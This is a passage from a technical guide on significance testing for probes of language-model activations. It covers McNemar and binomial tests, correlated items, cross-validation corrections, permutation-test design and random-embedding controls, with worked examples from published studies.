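In the invented example, layer 10 gets 142 of the 200 sentences right and the untrained copy gets 124. A binomial test with $p_0 = 0.62$ gives a p-value of about 0.005, which is too small because the test treats 62% as a known constant. The untrained copy's score comes from the same 200 sentences and is also subject to luck.

The exact McNemar test uses the item-by-item results. Suppose that the two probes compare as follows:

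| | Untrained copy right | Untrained copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer 10 right** | 102 | 40 |
| **Layer 10 wrong** | 22 | 36 |

The 138 sentences on which both probes are right or both are wrong don't favour either one. If the probes are equally accurate, each of the 62 sentences on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either probe. The number that favour layer 10 is then binomial with $n = 62$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, and the probability of 40 or more is about 0.015. Layer 10 leads by 9 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 1 to 17 points.

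The p-value depends on the number of disagreements in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals. If layer 10 alone had been right on 20 sentences and the untrained copy alone on 2, the totals would still have been 142 and 124, but the p-value would have been about 0.00006. Papers that compare probes should therefore report both disagreement counts.

When a paper gives only the totals, a reader can work out the least favourable case. In the emotion study by Bollepally and colleagues, the layer-11 probe classified 509 of 800 texts correctly and the word-count classifier 437. The two could have disagreed on at most 654 texts, with 363 favouring the probe and 291 favouring word counts. Even then, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.003. If the texts are independent, luck in the choice of test texts is a poor explanation of the 9-point lead.

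### When the test is exact

The binomial test is exact and needs no extra training when there is a single test set of independent items and the probe was fixed before being tested on them. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, call the test "perfectly valid" in this case. When they trained classifiers on random data and tested them on a separate random set, the accuracies followed the binomial distribution. It doesn't matter how many weights the probe has or how badly it overfitted, because overfitting to the training data can't help it guess the labels of independent test items.

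The binomial test is slightly conservative when the test set has fixed class counts and an uninformative probe leans towards one class, because the probe's number of correct answers varies less than if it guessed by coin flip. For example, if exactly 100 of 200 sentences are positive, a probe that always answers "yes" gets exactly 100 right every time.

Holding out a test set leaves fewer items for training the probe. Most large text datasets have enough items for both, but studies with a few dozen examples usually don't, so they use cross-validation.

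### Correlated test items

Many probing studies make one prediction per token, and tokens from the same sentence are rarely independent. They share a topic, an author and a context, so if the probe is wrong about one it is more likely to be wrong about the next. Suppose that every sentence has $m$ tokens, and that the correlation between the correctness of any two tokens in a sentence is $\rho$. The variance of the total number correct is then $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what the binomial formula assumes. Dividing the number of tokens by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information:

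$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 2,000 tokens in 100 sentences of 20 tokens each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, and the effective sample size is about 690. If the probe gets 52.5% of these tokens right, the ordinary binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.013. Using the effective sample size raises it to about 0.095.

The correlation can be much higher. If the property belongs to the whole sentence, such as its sentiment, and the probe gives all of its tokens the same answer, then $\rho = 1$ and the 2,000 tokens provide only as much information as 100 independent observations. Even a small correlation can matter if the groups are large. With documents of 1,000 tokens, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 11.

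Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, treat 600 EEG segments from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. The formula would give about 207 units with a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, and gives 30 only when $\rho = 1$. Counting people is safer when nobody has estimated the correlation, though it can waste a lot of information. A middle option is to calculate the accuracy for each sentence, document or person and compute the standard error from the variation between those accuracies.

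None of this helps if sentences from one document appear in both the training and test sets. The probe may then recognise the document, which raises its expected accuracy instead of just making it more variable. Baygin and colleagues point out that repeating such a split many times only gives a more stable estimate of this inflated accuracy.

### A chance level estimated from data

The binomial test treats $p_0$ as known, which is correct when a researcher has balanced the classes by design. A majority rate estimated from a sample has a standard error, which is about 3.5 percentage points for a true rate of 60% and a sample of 200.

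Suppose 60% of all sentences are negative but only 57% of those in the training sample are. A probe that always answers "negative" uses no information about individual sentences, yet on 200 new ones its accuracy will be significantly above a null of 57% at the nominal 5% level about one time in five.

The McNemar test avoids the problem by comparing the probe with the constant predictor on the same items. Relative to a predictor that always answers "negative", the probe gains one correct answer for each positive it finds and loses one for each false alarm. On a test set with 140 negatives and 60 positives, a probe that finds 25 positives and raises 15 false alarms gets 150 items right, 10 more than the constant predictor. The one-sided p-value is 0.077. A probe that finds 12 positives with 2 false alarms has the same accuracy, but its p-value is 0.006.

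### Cross-validation

The total number correct in pooled cross-validation results doesn't follow a binomial distribution, because the $n$ answers aren't independent. They come from probes that share most of their training data, and each test item also helps train the probes that classify items in the other folds.

Noirhomme and colleagues measured the effect with 10,000 datasets per condition. Each dataset contained 30, 50 or 100 items with random features and labels, so about 5% of the datasets should have been significant under a binomial test at the 5% level.

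| Cross-validation scheme | Random datasets significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8–10% |
| Ten-fold, repeated ten times | 7% |
| Five-fold, repeated ten times | 4–5% |
| Two-fold, repeated ten times | 0–1% |

The error can go in either direction. Noirhomme and colleagues suggest that dependence between the items widens the distribution, while repeating the procedure with new folds narrows it, as a larger test set would. The error also varies with the number of features. In another simulation, with a linear support vector machine, 100 items and leave-one-out testing, the false-positive rate fell from 13% with 40 features to 2% with 10,000. A researcher can't easily tell in advance whether the binomial test will be too lenient or too strict for a particular probe. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole cross-validation kept the false-positive rate at 5% or below in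 all of these simulations.

They found errors in both directions in real data as well. In one dataset, 16 patients with severe brain damage tried to answer questions through a brain–computer interface with four choices. Three patients passed the binomial test, with 7, 7 and 8 correct out of 14 (exact binomial p-values of 0.038, 0.038 and 0.010). Shuffling the labels gave p-values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only one result remained significant, and none did after a correction for testing 16 people. A significant result could change a diagnosis, since it suggests that an unresponsive patient is following instructions. In the other dataset, brain scans distinguished patients with Parkinson's disease from healthy people with 62% accuracy. This was significant when the researchers shuffled labels, but fell short of the binomial threshold of 66%.

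Combrisson and Jerbi were less worried, because the binomial thresholds on their random data were close to those from shuffled labels, and the small differences shrank as the sample grew. They accept that the binomial formula may be unsuitable below about 100 samples. Kohavi had earlier proved that the binomial model holds if the classifier is stable, meaning that removing a fold from the training data doesn't change its predictions. A strongly penalised probe trained on tens of thousands of examples may be close to stable. Noirhomme and colleagues doubt that classifiers trained on small datasets are, and don't say how large a dataset would have to be.

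Changing what counts as an observation does not fix the binomial test. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* reports simulated brain scans with no real effect, in which 15 blocks of scans served as the test sets. A binomial test that treated each block as one independent observation gave no significant results in 1,000 datasets, although about 50 false positives would be expected. Testing each block ten times in different pairings and counting every repetition as an observation greatly overstated the significance.

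Researchers still use the binomial test with cross-validation. *Differential Encoding of Odor and Place* (Mena, Baker and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 36 leave-one-out predictions of which of three odours a mouse had smelled. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* (Mohammadpour and Power, 2026) used a threshold of 57.1% for accuracies averaged over five runs of ten-fold cross-validation. Its two-class averages were between 68% and 91%, so a moderate error in the threshold would hardly affect its conclusion, but such an error could decide whether a probe at 58% counts as significant.

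### Comparing probes across folds

Researchers often use cross-validation to compare two representations, training a probe on each and calculating the difference in accuracy in every fold. An ordinary paired t-test divides the average difference by $s/\sqrt{J}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $J$ is the number of folds or random splits. The test assumes that the differences are independent, but they are not because the training sets overlap.

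Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Suppose that each difference has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have correlation $\rho$. The true variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

The sample variance $s^2$, however, averages only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, because differences that move together look less spread out than they are. Dividing one by the other shows that $s^2$ should be multiplied by $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$ instead of $1/J$. The correlation is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio substitute the share of the data used for testing, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}}+n_{\text{train}})$. The corrected variance of the average is then

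$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

With five folds, the multiplier rises from 0.2 to 0.45, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. Suppose one probe leads another by 4, 1, 5, 3 and 2 points in five folds. The average lead is 3 points. The ordinary standard error is 0.71 and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.013, while the corrected standard error is 1.06 and gives 0.047.

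The correction matters most when researchers repeat cross-validation many times. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) used 20 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, for which the corrected standard error is about 4.8 times the ordinary one. Without the correction, a researcher could make almost any consistent difference significant by running more repetitions, even without new data.

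Nadeau and Bengio tested the method on a letter-recognition task, drawing 500 samples of 300 examples each. The uncorrected test on repeated random splits rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the nominal 10%. The corrected test's rejection rate was close to 10% or slightly lower.

Their substitute for the correlation is still an approximation, because it assumes that the error on a test item depends on the item and the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. An unstable probe violates this assumption. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* cites a proof that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for all data distributions, so every such test involves a compromise. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) found that, in tests of whether an effect varies between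 units, the same correction was too cautious with few folds and too lenient with many.

With only five folds, replacing the t-test with a signed-rank test can make significance at the 0.05 level impossible. *HGPRGDel* (2026), which compares two methods for designing gene deletions, also used a signed-rank test, which depends only on the signs and order of the differences. With five folds, the test's smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^5 = 0.0625$, even if one method wins on every fold.

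## Permutation tests for probe accuracy

A permutation test builds its null distribution from the data instead of a formula. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, which breaks any connection between them and the activations, and reruns the analysis after each shuffle. The resulting accuracies form the null distribution. Shuffling keeps the class counts, so the researcher doesn't have to supply a chance level. The test also suits cross-validated accuracy, for which the binomial test can be too lenient or too strict.

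Fisher described permutation tests in 1935, assuming the researcher would go through every possible arrangement of the labels. Dwass examined using a random subset of the arrangements in 1957. Golland and Fischl applied the method to classifiers that sort medical scans into two groups. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA*, a paper on decoding brain activity, describes a general consensus in favour of permutation tests for cross-validated accuracy.

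### The procedure

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels across the examples and leave the activations in place.
3. Run the whole analysis again with the shuffled labels, including the choice of penalty and any other setting, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is

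$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

Suppose a researcher does this for layer 4 of the invented example, where the probe classified 58% of 200 sentences correctly. If 13 of 1,000 shuffled runs reach 58% or more, the p-value is 14/1,001, or about 0.014.

The third step is easy to get wrong. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten settings for the share of features to keep. In each of 10,000 shuffles, the researchers ran all ten settings and kept the highest accuracy. They then compared the real accuracies with these maxima. This is necessary because the highest real accuracy is also the best of ten, and the same applies when a probe's reported accuracy is the best of many layers.

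Du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, decoded imagined movements from the brain activity of severely injured patients. For each recording, they compared up to 84 combinations of channels, frequency bands, time windows and feature counts, and kept the one with the highest peak accuracy. One of their checks was a permutation test with 100 shuffles. They describe repeating the six-fold cross-validation for every shuffle, but do not mention repeating the selection of the best combination. If the shuffled runs used only the winning combination, the p-values are too small.

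### Why the formula adds 1

If $b$ of the $B$ shuffled scores match or beat the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Under the null hypothesis, the real score is one of $B+1$ scores that all arose in the same way, so it is equally likely to take any place in their ranking, and the probability that it is among the top $b+1$ is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using $b/B$ instead usually gives a p-value that is too small. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula, gives the conditions for it, and points out that it is the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the real data, if the unshuffled data count as one of the arrangements.

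A researcher who uses $b/B$ and rejects the null hypothesis at level $\alpha$ has a false-positive rate of

$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1}$$

where $\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor$ is $B\alpha$ rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a 5% level, that is 2/21, almost double the intended rate. More shuffles shrink the error, as the third column below shows.

| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value | False-positive rate of $b/B$ at the 5% level | Standard error of a p-value near 0.05 |
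|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 9.5% | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5.9% | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 5.5% | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 5.1% | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 5.0% | 0.002 |

The error matters most when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 of them will have a $b/B$ of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. The toolkit that *MVPANI* describes still uses the uncorrected share. It calculates the percentage of shuffled accuracies that equal or exceed the real one, without the added 1.

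The corrected formula is valid for any number of shuffles, but using too few reduces the test's power. With 20 shuffles, a probe is significant at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. A probe that would beat 99% of all possible shuffles fails to do this 18% of the time. With 100 shuffles, the same probe fails to reach the 5% level less than 1% of the time. If a researcher tests twelve layers and divides the 5% level by twelve to correct for this, at least 239 shuffles are needed for any layer to be significant. The last column of the table shows how much a borderline p-value changes with a new set of shuffles.

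Random shuffles can repeat one another or reproduce the original order, which makes the formula slightly too cautious. According to Phipson and Smyth, it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when the score has 1,000 possible values under shuffling. This error is irrelevant for 200 sentences, whose labels have about $10^{59}$ arrangements, but eight examples with four in each class have only 70 arrangements. If the probe treats the two classes alike, swapping their names doesn't change its accuracy, so at least two of the 70 arrangements match the real score. The p-value then can't be lower than 2/70, or 0.029, however many shuffles the researcher runs.

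### Exchangeability

Shuffled scores are a fair comparison only if shuffling would not change the joint distribution of activations and labels under the null hypothesis, a condition called exchangeability. It holds if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution, which is what Phipson and Smyth assume. It can also hold for dependent examples, for instance if every pair is equally correlated. In its course slides on decoding, the US National Institute of Mental Health corrects the common belief that permutation tests make no assumptions. According to the slides, a permutation test corrects for a confound only if the shuffling models that confound accurately.

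The slides also state that the true chance level in cross-validation is unbiased. The leave-one-out results of Kohavi and of Austin and colleagues contradict this. A permutation test accounts for the bias in their cases because the shuffled runs share it. Kohavi's majority guesser would score 0% on both the real labels and every shuffle.

The recordings of du Bois and colleagues show how the order of the data can violate exchangeability. Their assessment runs had six blocks of 15 trials, and the patient was instructed to imagine the same movement throughout a block. Brain recordings drift over time, so neighbouring trials tend to be similar even if the patient isn't following the instructions. The real labels change only between blocks, so they can line up with the drift, which labels shuffled trial by trial rarely do. A classifier could therefore be more accurate on the real labels than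 on the shuffled ones just by detecting the drift.

Shuffling whole blocks would keep this structure, but six blocks, three per movement, can be arranged in only 20 ways. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.05, or 0.10 if the classifier treats the two movements alike. A single assessment run has too few blocks for this test to be convincing. The training runs avoided the problem because they presented 60 trials in random order, which makes the labels exchangeable by design.

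### Training labels, test labels or both

With a single held-out test set, a researcher can keep the trained probe and shuffle only the test labels. This takes little compute because it needs no retraining, and it tests whether the probe's predictions are related to the labels of those items. It also accounts for any bias the probe has towards one class. If the probe always predicts "yes", every shuffle gives the same score as the real labels, so the p-value is 1.

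The MVPANI procedure instead shuffles the training labels, trains a new classifier on them and scores it against the real test labels. This is reasonable for one split, but cross-validation uses every item for both training and testing, and in the real analysis an item has the same label each time. If the researcher shuffles the training labels separately in every fold, an item has several unrelated labels, and the predictions in different folds are less dependent on each other than in the real analysis.

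With leave-one-out testing, shuffling the labels separately for each fold should make the null distribution almost binomial. The permutation test would then be too lenient, as Noirhomme and colleagues found the binomial test to be. Shuffling all labels once, before dividing the data into folds, avoids this because each item keeps the same shuffled label in every fold. *MVPA permutation schemes* finds that relabelling the whole dataset once preserves more of the real dataset's structure than relabelling each fold separately.

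### Shuffling within and between groups

Probing data usually come in groups, such as sentences, documents or authors. Restricting the shuffle to these groups changes the null hypothesis.

| What the researcher shuffles | What the shuffle preserves | What a small p-value counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Labels across all examples | Overall class counts | No relation of any kind between labels and activations |
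| Labels within each document | Class counts of each document | No relation among examples from the same document |
| Labels of whole documents | Agreement of labels within a document | No relation between a document's label and its activations |
| Labels within groups of similar words | Relation of the label to word frequency, length and so on | No relation among words that are alike in these respects |

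Shuffling within groups suits labels that vary inside a group. *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns* decoded which of six sounds people were remembering and shuffled the labels only within each scanner run. Each run kept its class counts, so differences between runs could not be mistaken for differences between sounds. Brain-decoding software uses similar groups to divide data into folds. In *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* (Hebart, Görgen and Haynes, 2015), a "chunk" is a set of data that must stay together, typically one scanner run.

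If all examples in a group share a label, shuffling labels within the group changes nothing, so the researcher has to shuffle whole groups. In the earlier case of 2,000 tokens from 100 sentences, suppose a sentiment probe gives all tokens in a sentence the same answer. An accuracy of 55% then means 55 sentences right out of 100, which a guesser would match or beat about 18% of the time. If the researcher shuffles the labels of single tokens instead, the shuffled scores vary by only about one percentage point around 50%, and the probe beats practically all of them.

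Shuffling tokens within a sentence can also remove too much structure, because it destroys the order of the labels. In English, for example, nouns often follow articles, and shuffled tags lose this pattern. Swapping whole label sequences between inputs, as Jiang did, preserves the order.

### Matched groups in the WordNet study

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used shuffling within matched groups to study when a language model learns the meaning of words. They probed the rows of the model's readout, the matrix that turns the last layer's output into a score for each token. Each token has one row, and the probes take these weights as input instead of activations, but the test works the same way. For each of 35 word categories from WordNet, a database of English, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the category's tokens from all others. The median balanced accuracy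 in Pythia-160M, a small model with public training checkpoints, rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

A probe could be accurate without any information about meaning if the tokens in a category tended to be frequent or capitalised, because it could pick them out by those features. He and colleagues therefore sorted tokens into bins by frequency, length, row size, spacing and token class, and shuffled category labels only within bins. They also trained probes on random sets of tokens matched on the same features. By step 512 of about 143,000 training steps, probe accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of both null distributions for 33 of the 35 categories, and by step 1,000 it did so for all 35.

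The test used only 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the 20 shuffled values, which with the usual interpolation is just above the second highest. A category that beats 19 of the 20 shuffles can therefore pass with a p-value of 2/21, or 0.095. About three of 35 categories might pass one such test by luck. This hardly weakens a result of 33 out of 35, but it means that passing is not strong evidence for any single category.

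A more serious problem was that several tokens can be variants of one word, such as "dog" and "Dog". For 37% of the test tokens in the categories, the training data contained a variant of the same word. These variants usually have the same real label, so a probe can label a test token by recognising the word. Shuffling broke this match because spacing and capitalisation put the variants in different bins. Probes trained on shuffled labels could not benefit from the leak, so the null distribution was too low.

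When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell only to 0.841. But one category, *noun.relation*, dropped to 0.500 at every checkpoint, so its earlier score came entirely from the variants. They did not repeat the shuffles with the new split, but compared with the old null distributions, 32 categories still passed at step 512 and 34 from step 1,000 on. Shuffling the labels of whole words instead of single tokens would have given the null distribution the same leak as the real data.

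The study also used a restricted shuffle for data ordered in time. He and colleagues tracked six measures of change over training to find out when the readout changes most, and looked for a period when all six were high. For the null distribution, they shifted each measure in time by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start. This preserves the shape of each curve and removes only the alignment between them. With 200 such shifts, the early peak had a p-value of 0.005 in two Pythia models and 0.04 in a third, but 0.12 in OLMo-2-7B.

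### Shuffling features instead of labels

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) compares two permutation tests. The usual one shuffles the labels to test whether the classifier has found a real connection between the data and the classes. The other keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the values of each feature separately among examples of the same class, to test whether the classifier uses the dependence between features. Within each class, every feature keeps its distribution, but the features no longer vary together.

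Suppose one activation in a network equals the class, +1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, and a second activation contains only that same noise. A linear probe can subtract the second from the first and classify every example correctly. Shuffling each activation separately within classes breaks the match between their noise, so the second activation becomes useless and the best possible accuracy falls to about 63%. The label test and the feature test both give small p-values. If the noise in the two activations had been independent from the start, shuffling within classes would not change their joint distribution, so the feature test would find no effect, though the label test could still give a small p-value.

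The feature test can also give a p-value close to 1 when the features are strongly dependent, because dependence can limit the probe's accuracy instead of helping it. Suppose ten activations are exact copies of the first one above. A probe on them reaches 63%, since the copies add no information. Shuffling within classes turns them into ten readings with independent noise, and a probe that averages them reaches about 85%. For probing, a small p-value in the feature test is evidence that the probe combines activations in a way that their separate distributions can't explain, but it doesn't show whether the network does the same.

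### A small p-value and its possible sources

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used a careful label permutation test but needed another comparison to interpret the result. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, received 100 prompts that conflicted mildly with values such as kindness, and it responded to 42 of them by asking for clarification instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its response, and trained probes on them to predict whether the model would ask for clarification.

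With 8,192 numbers per activation vector and only 100 examples, overfitting was a serious risk. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty by a second cross-validation inside each training set. For every fourth layer, the permutation test repeated this whole procedure on 200 shuffles, or about 4,000 times in all. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 on, the real accuracy was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of about 0.005.

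Layer 20 and the best layer both have the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give, even though their accuracies differ by more than 12 points. P-values at this limit can't be used to rank layers.

Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. This probe predicted the larger model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that the prompts that led to clarifying questions were more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity. The probe's accuracy is about four standard errors above 0.5 by a rough binomial calculation, so it would probably have passed the permutation test too.

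The permutation test rejects the hypothesis that activations and labels are unrelated, but it does not show whether the relation comes from the model's tendency to ask questions or from the wording of the prompt. At layer 20, the large model's probe beat every shuffle but led the small model's probe by only 2 points. At the best layer, the lead was 14 points. Jalal-Kamali concludes that ambiguity alone does not explain this margin, but accepts that the larger model may process the same prompt in more detail. Jalal-Kamali does not test the 14-point lead for significance, and it is quite uncertain with 100 prompts.

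Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar ambiguity would be a stricter test, if someone could rate ambiguity well. Drawing the null distribution from untrained networks instead of shuffled labels would test for information available without training the network. Control tasks address a different concern, because their random labels follow a fixed rule that a probe can learn. Using the same shuffle for every layer tested preserves the correlation between layers.

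Jalal-Kamali instead changed the activations. Adding the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 40 raised the rate of clarifying questions on 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Removing this direction from every layer reduced the number of questions from 21 to 9 in one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The direction therefore influences the behaviour, which a permutation test could not have shown.

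## Random vectors and random labels as controls on the probe

Researchers use random vectors and random labels to check whether a probe has memorised its task, for instance by learning a label for each word. These controls can detect memorisation only if the randomised data still contain whatever the probe could have memorised. Many published controls remove that information along with everything else, so a probe of any capacity fails on them.

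### What papers mean by random embeddings

At least three controls are called "random embeddings", and they differ in what information about the input the vectors retain. In the table, a word type is a distinct word and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types.

| Control | What a vector still identifies | Expected held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random vector for each example | Nothing | Class-frequency baseline |
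| Real activations reassigned among examples | Nothing about the example it now belongs to | Class-frequency baseline |
| One fixed random vector per word type | The word | As high as the word alone allows |

With fresh random vectors, a test vector has no relation to any training vector, so nothing the probe memorised can help it predict the test labels. A score clearly above the baseline is a sign of leakage. For example, if a researcher balances the data by copying examples of a rare class before splitting it, copies of the same random vector end up in both the training and the test set, and the probe can recognise them.

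In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labeled 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others". They trained a linear probe to predict these labels from BERT's last-layer activations. As a control, they replaced each token's activations with 768 normally distributed random numbers that had the same standard deviation as the real activations. Accuracy was 94% with the real activations and 47% with the random numbers.

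The control's 47% accuracy is a poor reference point because always answering "others" would have scored 70.1%. The control probably fell below that rate because Bei and colleagues gave rare classes more weight in training. The real probe beats the control by 47 points, but it beats always answering "others" by only 24. Macro-F1 is less affected by the imbalance. On that measure, the real probe scored 0.78 and the control 0.20, which is also what guessing each of the five classes in proportion to its frequency would give.

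Bei and colleagues intended the control to test, among other things, whether the probe had memorised its training data, but a fresh random vector for each token can't test this. Pronouns make up 60% of the character tokens, and words such as "he" occur in both the training and the test set. A probe on the BERT activations could have learned that "he" is a character. A probe on fresh vectors could not, because each occurrence of "he" had an unrelated vector. The 25 causality tokens also repeat, as they are all occurrences of seven words. Using one fixed random vector per word would have made the control much harder to beat.

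Reassigning real activations among the examples has the same effect as shuffling the labels. One reassignment gives a single draw from the null distribution of a permutation test, so computing a p-value requires many reassignments. The advantage over random vectors with a matching standard deviation is that reassignment keeps the exact distribution of the activations, including correlations between dimensions and any unusually large values, which the random vectors lack.

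In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used this design to study whether a linear probe can predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the sentence's representation alone. They scored the probe by its F1 against the model's most likely answer, and by the KL divergence between the probe's and the model's answer probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match. These are the results for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

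| Question about the sentence | Possible answers | F1, real | F1, reassigned | KL, real | KL, reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| True or false | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The control F1 scores are close to one divided by the number of answers, as they should be when nothing has leaked. The control is also useful for KL divergence, which has no obvious chance level. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence when asked about fact and opinion, so even the control reached a divergence as low as 0.16. A low value for the real probe on that question would therefore be weak evidence that the probe works.

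Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, probed seven language models for four concepts, including ambition and envy. For their "random embeddings" control, they randomised the tokens that went into the model, so the activations were real but came from meaningless text. They trained the probe on these activations and tested it on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer, and random labels had the same effect. They conclude from this that their probes do not learn the concepts themselves, but a probe of any capacity would do as badly, as with the shuffled labels in the emotion study. *What are They Thinking?* also reports that a probe on the average of the uncontextualised embedding-layer vectors detected ambition with 87% accuracy, so much of the answer could be predicted from the words alone.

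A random vector that is fixed for each word type still identifies the word. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so a linear probe can adjust its answer for one word with little effect on the others. For many tasks, knowing the word is almost enough to predict the label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two contextual layers above it. Their probe on the context-free layer assigned the right part-of-speech tag, out of 45, to 93.7% of test tokens. ELMo builds these vectors from a word's spelling, so they also help with words missing from the training data. Random vectors would not help with those words, but they could serve much the same purpose for words the training data includes.

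### How much a linear probe can memorise

The capacity of a linear probe depends on the number of distinct vectors and their dimension. Thomas Cover's counting theorem, published in 1965, makes this exact for two classes. Suppose $n$ points are in general position, which means that they have no accidental alignments. In a plane, for instance, no three may lie on one line. The number of ways to label the points that a linear classifier with $N$ adjustable values can fit perfectly is

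$$C(n,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

A probe on $d$-dimensional vectors has one weight per dimension and an offset, so $N = d+1$.

The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Every labelling that the classifier can fit on $n$ points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some boundary that fits the old points also passes through the new one, because a slight shift can then put the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable value, so $C(n,N-1)$ labellings extend in both ways. This gives $C(n+1,N) = C(n,N) + C(n,N-1)$, which the sum above satisfies.

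For three points in a plane, $N = 3$ and the formula gives all 8 possible labellings. For four points, it gives 14 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different labels.

When $n \le N$, the sum equals $2^n$, so the probe can fit every labelling. With 1,000 examples and 4,096-dimensional activations, a linear probe can reach 100% training accuracy on any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips. Its training accuracy therefore gives no information about the representations. The same holds for more than two classes, because the probe can separate each class from all the others.

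For $n > N$ points, the share of labellings that the probe can fit equals the probability that $n-1$ fair coin flips give fewer than $N$ heads. This share is exactly one half at $n = 2N$ and falls quickly around that point. For 4,096-dimensional vectors, a linear probe can fit almost all labellings of 7,500 points, half the labellings of 8,194 points, and almost none of the labellings of 9,000 points.

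The ambition data of Abdelwahab and colleagues come close to this limit. They trained on about 8,300 texts, and one of their models, Llama-3-8B, has 4,096-dimensional activations, so a probe on it could have perfectly fitted about one in eight random labellings. When they compressed the layer 15 activations to 80 dimensions before probing, held-out accuracy was still 80%, compared with 91% for all 4,096. A probe with 80 weights can fit almost none of the labellings of 8,300 points, so compression limits the probe's capacity, which their random labels and random inputs do not.

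Points can also fail to be in general position. At the embedding layer, all texts that end in the same token have the same final-token vector, and no probe can give identical vectors different labels. Likewise, if every word type has one fixed vector, the number of distinct points is the size of the vocabulary, however many tokens the corpus contains. A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional vectors could memorise an arbitrary label for each of about 4,000 words, and those labels would still be right when the words reappeared in the test set.

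In contextual layers, the vectors for a word's occurrences form a cluster instead of a single point. Cover's theorem does not give the probe's capacity to memorise labels for clusters, so researchers have to measure it.

### Control tasks

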